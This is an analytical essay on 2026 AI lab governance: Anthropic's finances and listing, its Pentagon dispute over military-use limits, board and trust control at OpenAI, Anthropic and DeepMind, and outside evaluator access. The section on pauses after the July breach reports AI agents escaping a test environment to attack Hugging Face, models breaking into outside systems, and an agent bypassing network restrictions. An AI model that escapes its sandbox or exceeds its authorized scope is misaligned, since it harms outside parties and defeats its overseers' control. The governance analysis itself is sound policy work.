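By a rough estimate, Anthropic has enough cash to cover a six-month delay to its next model several times over. If half of the $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, the average bill is about $110 billion a year. The company's other costs were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion a quarter during the delay, Anthropic would pay out about $63 billion and take in about $34 billion, a shortfall of some $30 billion. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised $81.3 billion from its public offering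 and $26 billion in a private placement. That makes roughly $239 billion, before subtracting whatever it has spent since June. The average also overstates the near-term bill, since the company spent just $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year.

If customers drifted to rivals during a two-year halt and revenue fell by half, the same assumptions give a shortfall of about $185 billion, more than three-quarters of the cash. The company could therefore meet its contracts through a delay of months, but a halt of years would threaten its survival.

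They also fix how much computing power Anthropic pays for, but not how it uses that power. During a delay, it could use the same chips to run existing models for customers or to do safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety research took 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. In practice, a manager with idle processors that are already paid for will feel some pressure to train something on them.

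Plans bind a company less than contracts do, but people inside it can treat them as equally binding. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, because releases drive usage and revenue. Thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. Anthropic's leaders can drop either idea without being sued by a supplier, but they have now told investors that the business depends on both.

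The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. But investors may have limited power to do so while the founders together control just over half of the ordinary votes.

The best recent evidence on whether a lab will delay a release is Claude Mythos. Anthropic could have sold the model, but in April 2026 it restricted access to selected partners because Mythos was so able to find security flaws. A model of the same class, with extra safeguards, went on general sale on June 9, while the original is still restricted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out to NPR that Anthropic held Mythos back when its leaders "felt they were leading the pack". On his account, a lab's lead over its rivals matters more to such a decision than its debts. Anthropic has yet to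 face a comparable choice as a listed company that is behind its rivals.

Money can also leave a lab open to influence. A company with $239 billion can refuse a customer, and it has less need to please the next investor than a company two months from missing payroll. Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers also gives them influence. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, so a condition that either put in a contract renewal would be hard to refuse. Customers who pay by use can leave quickly. According to the Hindustan Times, the number of organizations that pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year has grown in twelve months from under 1,000 to almost 12,000, and a coordinated demand from the largest few hundred would get attention.

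According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival labs that train their models on Claude's answers. That is around $2 billion over nine months. To enforce its existing rules strictly, the company would have to give up that income, but managers could overlook violations without changing the rules.

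OpenAI has taken a similar route, though its terms are less public. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026)). Amazon and Nvidia are also its suppliers. Its thousands of staff and outside investors have not stopped it from moving quickly. In December 2025, according to Reuters, Sam Altman reportedly declared an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, paused side projects and moved teams onto the main product. But he was speeding up work OpenAI already wanted to do, so the episode is weak evidence that anyone could redirect the company towards something it did not want.

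Lévesque makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different legal structures, all three end up following the market and settle every tension in favor of their financial interest. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the obvious test of that claim, because the company lost a customer by keeping a rule.

### The Pentagon and the two limits

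The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 for various military operations, according to an appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That November, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a contractor whose software helps with military intelligence and targeting, to supply Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Anthropic's chief executive later said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. By then agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation.

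Labs depend on government for more than contracts, which makes them easier for officials to influence. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which shields American labs from some competition, and its licensing rules affect where they can put data centers abroad. Data centers at home need permits and grid connections. A lab that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity needs them to open on time, so it may drop a position that annoys officials who can delay them. But officials change after elections, and they can use the same powers to demand safety testing as easily as to discourage it.

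Anthropic prohibited the military from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that these limits were in Anthropic's contracts and in safeguards built into Claude. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Amodei refused, arguing that current systems are not reliable enough to run weapons on their own and cannot exercise the judgment of trained troops.

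In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the actions President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took against Anthropic on February 27 and March 3, 2026. They designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned all defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defense contractors, the ban, applied literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the companies that supply most of its computing.

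Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different legal powers, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic in California at a preliminary stage |
| April 8 | Appeals judges in Washington decline to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Lin sets aside the designation before her |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
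| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government asks the full court to refuse |

In California, Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views. The appeals court in Washington considered the narrower question of whether the Defense Department could exclude the company under a 2018 law on supply chains. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California findings and no reason to doubt that the company meant well. Under this law, they considered only Anthropic's conduct, which was to build restrictions into Claude that stop the model from doing certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared the company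 might change the model to refuse work the department considered authorized.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept it because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a prediction. The government's lawyers opposed the request, arguing that the dispute raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

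Anthropic kept both limits throughout, so Lévesque's claim that the labs settle every tension in favor of money is too strong. But calling them a founding norm that held under pressure also needs some qualification.

Anthropic took on defense work three years after its founding, so the limits aren't founding rules in the strict sense. Its leaders were applying an older concern about safety to a new kind of customer. Kreps questioned even this, asking NPR what part of supplying a targeting contractor was "AI for humanity". A critic could say that Anthropic had already compromised its founding norm in 2024, and that the two limits are what was left of it. It is also too early to call the limits an imprint, because the founders still run the company.

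Anthropic could also afford to refuse one large customer in what was its best year yet. In April the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of an army in an active conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic's accounts support their view of the size of the harm. In the quarter that began four weeks after the designation, the company took in $11.6 billion, more than twice its revenue for the whole of 2025. It might have earned more without the dispute, and the original ban on contractors could have been ruinous if the government had enforced it in full. Its leaders may also have judged that giving in would drive away staff who had joined for the sake of safety, in which case refusing served both the company's principles and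 its interests.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes the work and then keeps control over which lawful missions its product will perform, because a commander can't base plans on a tool that may refuse. His worry would be reasonable even if every limit Anthropic has set so far were wise, because the company could add others later. It is also an argument against letting a few people at a private lab settle questions that elected governments usually decide.

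The ruling has made it legally riskier for other labs that supply the military to train limits into their models. A limit in a contract has to be enforced, and a future manager can negotiate it away. Training the limit into the model makes it more durable, but the appeals majority treated that training as the evidence of risk. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that no company can promise to build its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were writing in support of Anthropic and had reason to put it strongly. Still, a smaller lab that depends on defense work, and has no $239 billion to fall back on, would have to take that possibility seriously before writing its first restriction.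 The Pentagon also remains interested in Mythos, which gives Anthropic some bargaining power that a smaller lab would lack.

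## Who can change the rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Whether Anthropic keeps its two limits on military use depends on who has the power to drop them. At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, which hires and can fire the chief executive. The charter sets out the company's purpose and how many votes each class of share carries. Anyone who wants to change that purpose has to persuade the managers, replace the directors or amend the charter.

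OpenAI and Anthropic changed this arrangement to make it harder for investors to pull the companies away from their missions. DeepMind's founders wanted a similar change but didn't get it.

### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, so nobody could buy control of it, but it also couldn't sell shares to pay for computing. In 2019 it therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman, the chief executive, had helped design it that way.

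In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of it, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Ordinary shares replaced shares with capped returns. The Foundation was previously entitled to all returns above the caps; it now gets about a quarter of any gain.

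On paper the nonprofit's board had the last word under all three forms. In 2023 the directors used that power against Altman.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors had the authority to do this without anyone's approval. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, most of whom threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

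OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Much of a lab's value lies in people who can resign, and OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. The staff held equity in a company valued at more than $80 billion. That equity would have been worth far less if their colleagues had left, so even an employee who sympathized with the board had a financial reason to want Altman back.

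The crisis is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the firing. The directors also explained very little to the staff at the time. A board that published alarming test results and stopped one release, a smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, might keep more of its employees' support.

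The crisis was also a sensitive period, because it changed OpenAI's leadership within a week. The people who gained from it could threaten to take their labor or money elsewhere. TIME describes the board that followed as better suited to a high-growth company than to a research lab worried about the dangers of AI.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to object to its 2025 restructuring, and he set conditions. Under the resulting agreement, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

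Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that these protections are stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. So a state official seems to have helped change the rules governing a ten-year-old lab when the lab needed something from him. This is evidence against the view that outsiders can no longer shape the established companies.

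It is harder to say whether the committee would use its power. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Aprill said that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

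The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation's stake would lose $26 billion on paper, and a director could sincerely object that this money was meant for charity.

OpenAI's internal advisory group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of a problem and choose to overrule that decision. If its members are unsure and do nothing, the release goes ahead.

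### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing powerful AI safely. During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

Anthropic had by then set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that all the main ways of holding directors to account under corporate law push them to put stockholders' financial interests first. This is damaging when a business harms people who never agreed to bear the consequences, as when a factory pollutes or a bank's failure endangers other banks. Anthropic's leaders thought advanced AI could do very great harm of this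 kind, so they wanted people who weren't investors to choose some of the directors.

The Trust acts through a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and which the trustees can't sell. They use it to elect and remove directors, but they have no vote on other shareholder business and don't run the company day to day. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

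The Trust is designed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees might be good at spotting a conflict of interest but still miss a flaw in a safety test.

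*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's charter, found that amending the charter to modify the Trust required a shareholder vote and the approval of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three the Trust was due to elect.

By October 2026, a few weeks before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the Trust was entitled to fill four of them (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). One of the four was vacant, so the Trust didn't have a majority. The board had three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive would break any tie.

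### The founders' 50.1 percent

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest public offering on record. Before trading opened, Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start". The voting rules in force when investors bought their shares were much newer than the company.

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. In the first draft, the Trust had control and the founders had no special share. A later amendment added one, called Class F, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC. It always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

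Founder LLC's members are the seven co-founders, and each has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four can therefore outvote the other three and every public investor combined. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

If the seven founders can't reach a majority, the special share's votes generally split in the same proportion as those of Class A shareholders, who hold the ordinary shares that the public can buy. For example, if those shareholders split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the special share's 50.1 percent of the vote does too, so the public shareholders decide the outcome.

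Founders at other companies often hold shares with ten votes each, and their percentage of the vote falls as the company issues more stock. By contrast, Anthropic's Class F share would still give its founders 50.1 percent of the vote if the company doubled the number of ordinary shares, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, divided almost equally, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and these give them votes beyond the 50.1 percent.

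Large partners get little say at Anthropic's shareholder meetings. The company created another class of shares, Class N, mainly for strategic business partners. These shares generally carry no vote, so a supplier that invests through them can't help elect directors.

Under Delaware law, a company's board and shareholders must normally both approve a change to its charter. The Trust chooses most of the board and the founders control the shareholder vote, so either can probably block a change to the purpose stated in Anthropic's charter. Neither is guaranteed a say in whether Anthropic releases a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board.

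### The seventh seat

Press accounts disagree about who chooses Anthropic's board. NPR and Stokel-Walker report that the Trust chooses four directors and the shareholders, in practice the founders, choose three. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that each side chooses three and the Trust nominates the seventh. She writes that the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

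| Who fills the seats | October 2026, before the listing | After the listing (NPR, Stokel-Walker) | After the listing (Ortutay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 4 | 3 |
| Shareholders | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The Trust, with the committee's consent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions may describe the same arrangement. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Ortutay, says the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who form a majority. The word "generally" leaves room for an extra condition on one of the Trust's four seats. A reporter summarizing a long document is more likely to omit a consent clause than to invent one, so Ortutay's version is probably more accurate. But this inference rests on a few quoted words, and the difference between the two versions could decide a serious dispute.

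Suppose the Trust wants to stop a release that the three shareholder-elected directors support. If it fully controls four seats, it can replace any of its own directors who disagree and win four to three. If it fully controls only three, the outcome depends on a seventh director whom neither side can install alone. If that seat were vacant, the vote would be three to three. If the listed company had kept the old tie-breaking rule, Amodei would break the tie, and the founders could win by withholding their consent to a new director.

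Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects the members of that committee to be independent directors but exempts "controlled companies". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board. By Ortutay's account, the Trust's formal majority helped a founder join the committee that can veto the Trust's choice for the deciding seat.

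### Dissolving the Trust, and outliving the founders

The founders and shareholders can also abolish the Trust. NPR reports that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders must approve. Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, described to NPR how founders and employees could ally to "neutralize" the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model.

The unanimity requirement protects the Trust quite well, because any one founder can block a change by refusing to agree. It is less clear how much protection the shareholder vote adds. If the founders' special share counted towards that vote, seven founders who agreed would already have a majority, and the vote would add nothing. Tallarita and thezvi both say the founders would need the employees' help, which suggests that other shareholders' votes matter.

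The trustees may also hold back because the founders could remove them. They would probably be most cautious when all seven founders opposed them, which is also when an independent check would be most useful.

The special share has no expiry date, so the founders could keep it for decades. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company waits another 450 days and then takes the share back without paying for it. The founders' majority would therefore last about eighteen months after the group fell below three.

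The Trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. A staggered board slows a takeover because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors each year. Most large American companies have moved from staggered boards to electing all their directors annually. Anthropic's founders chose a staggered board for a time when they would no longer be there to block a buyer.

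The founders are deliberately trying to create an imprint through these provisions. They have written rules for conditions that don't exist yet, and those rules won't really be tested until the founders have gone.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but no separate legal body protects that mission. DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. No trust or foundation appoints DeepMind's leaders, and Alphabet's management can change the unit's budget or aims without asking any outside party.

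After selling the company to Google in 2014, DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure that would have limited the parent company's control. Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that May. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The founders probably had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still turn down the offer.

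A subsidiary can be very easy to change for the people who own or run its parent company, and almost impossible for anyone else. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Together with Google's chief executive, they could make DeepMind adopt a stricter release rule within weeks, or drop it just as fast.

Google also shows how little an unenforceable promise can bind a company. Ortutay recalls that Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 listing. The motto had no legal force, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it.

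### Did the listing freeze Anthropic's rules?

A company's rules may become harder to change once it sells shares to the public, because investors bought on published terms and can sue if someone changes those terms. According to Legal 500, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company, are in court in Delaware because they tried to add founder control seven years after it listed. Meta faces a challenge in the same court over a plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. Anthropic's founders got similar control by amending a draft before the company sold any shares to the public.

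But listed companies can still make large changes when shareholders agree. Veeva Systems, a software developer, went public in 2013 with a conventional structure and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Anthropic's founders could make such changes even more easily than Veeva's managers could, because they already have a majority of the votes. The listing therefore seems to have made it harder to pass changes that the founders oppose or that other shareholders would fight in court, but to have had much less effect on changes that the founders and the Trust both want.

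The drafts better fit the idea that the listing was itself a sensitive period. Anthropic had filed its first confidential draft by June 2026, and by late September Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* had described the new founder vehicle. In about four months, a five-year-old company worth more than a trillion dollars had moved the majority of its shareholder votes to seven people. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company said the new structure had no direct precedent among public companies.

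Very few people could influence Anthropic's filing while the drafts were confidential. They became public on October 26, 24 days before trading began, although leaks had revealed the main features in September. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that reviews such filings, apparently got Anthropic to cut some boasts, including a claim about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Legal 500 infers this from the edits, since the regulator's comments were not yet public. Nothing suggests that anyone outside the company and its advisers shaped the control terms.

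California's attorney general had more influence over OpenAI in 2025 because OpenAI needed him not to object. An outsider whose objections a company can ignore gains little from a sensitive period, even when much is changing.

OpenAI's planned listing may give outsiders another chance to change the rules. The company filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the listing. If the listing goes the way Anthropic's did, the founders, investors and lawyers will settle many of its terms before the public sees them. However, OpenAI will have less freedom than Anthropic did, because it has already made commitments to the attorney general about who controls the board.

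### Whether the legal form matters

Lévesque's claim that the labs all end up following the market comes from her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The three companies state nearly the same mission under very different structures, and OpenAI has changed its structure. If legal form mattered a great deal, they should behave differently. Her main explanation for why they don't is that training and running AI models takes so much capital that every lab has to keep raising money, whatever its charter.

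OpenAI's history supports her argument. The nonprofit created the capped-profit company to attract investment, and the 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, well before it went public.

But she could compare only labs that had agreed to raise large sums, because a lab that refused outside money would have fallen behind, and nobody would include it in a study of leading AI companies. These labs may still differ in what they do once they have the money.

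The terms of Anthropic's listing also count against the argument that a need for capital hands control to investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in one offering, but the shares it sold carry too few votes to outvote four people. Investors bought them even though Anthropic had warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. At least in a year of high demand, then, a lab can raise money without handing over the votes.

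Supporters of founder control say it preserves a company's mission. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his 2022 takeover offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer would also need the founders' votes.

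But protecting founders from investors also protects their bad decisions. Reuters notes that Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, resisted shareholder activists for years when they raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The shareholders wanted more caution, and founder control made it easier to ignore them.

It also doesn't protect a company from its founders' financial interests. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would leave each of them about $4 billion of a $20 billion stake. The pledge weakens the motive of personal gain, but a founder may still care a great deal about how much there is to give away.

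## What has made established labs change course

The large AI labs still seem able to change course. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, and by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had interrupted training, held back models and let outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's founders have the votes to rewrite its rules, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release. If the labs could no longer change, such powers would probably go mostly unused.

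### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The main parts of the new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The promise had lasted 29 months, about half the five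 years the engineer's example assumed for a rule at a lab.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

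If Karnofsky is right, the promise was always weaker than it looked. Unlike the US Constitution, Anthropic's policy was easy to change, because the company didn't need any rival, customer or government to agree.

Three days after version 3.0 took effect, the Trump administration began to punish Anthropic for keeping its two limits on military use. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping those limits, but it could have lost its place among the leading labs if it had paused for a long time while rivals carried on. That difference is probably a large part of why it dropped its promise to pause but kept the limits.

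The 2023 policy may have had a more lasting effect outside Anthropic. GovAI describes safety frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Someone who helped write the policy could therefore have had more influence on those laws than on Anthropic's later conduct, though legislators had other sources too.

A law doesn't necessarily determine a lab's voluntary policy, either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He thinks Anthropic wrote the framework for the law and takes its own policy seriously. But a company might promise more in a voluntary policy if it can't be fined for falling short.

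Revision has also become routine. Anthropic's changelog for the policy lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of these may only correct the wording, in which case the count overstates how much has changed. The last of the five came just before the year's most serious incident, so that incident can't explain any of them.

### Pauses after the July breach

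In mid-July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other admissions of misbehaving models followed, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic found that its models, too, had broken into outside systems during tests. It then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

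In September another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. The company then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

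These pauses interrupted work the companies wanted to do, so they are better evidence of flexibility than Altman's "code red" of 2025. However, the companies both imposed the pauses and decided when to lift them. A promise to resume when confident doesn't specify who must be confident or how confident they must be.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. This was probably the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, but it concerned a single model, and OpenAI isn't bound to decide the same way about the next one.

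### Amodei changes his mind about speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued that companies should make models more capable at a slower pace, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic promised the same day to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

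Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency with power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His September essay went further and called for the whole field to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones in July could do catastrophic damage.

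An open letter called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two to study them would be useful.

Employees were pressing for something similar. Amodei's essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees, so staff had apparently expressed the idea before he endorsed it. Altman replied that pacing had been "a primary topic" of OpenAI's discussions in recent weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had just brought safety fears to a wide audience.

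None of this shows how much the letter mattered. A chief executive may adopt his employees' slogan because they persuaded him, or because he already agreed and found it useful.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A company in front loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, but it fits a pattern at Anthropic. The revised policy makes a pause depend on having a lead, and Gadinis explained the restriction of Mythos similarly. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic would show the same restraint if it fell behind.

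### What became of the evaluator pledges

Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within a day. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't commit his company to any policy.

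Both labs then tried to keep considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Soni reports in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* that Anthropic later became more open in the talks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work inside the company.

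OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. It had signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Soni and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Apollo's public statements.

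| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and records, for four agreed topics |
| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
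| Right to object | May dispute redactions in public | May explain publicly how redactions and other limits affected its work |

Apollo's team also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about her managers.

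The other three agreements are even narrower in some respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

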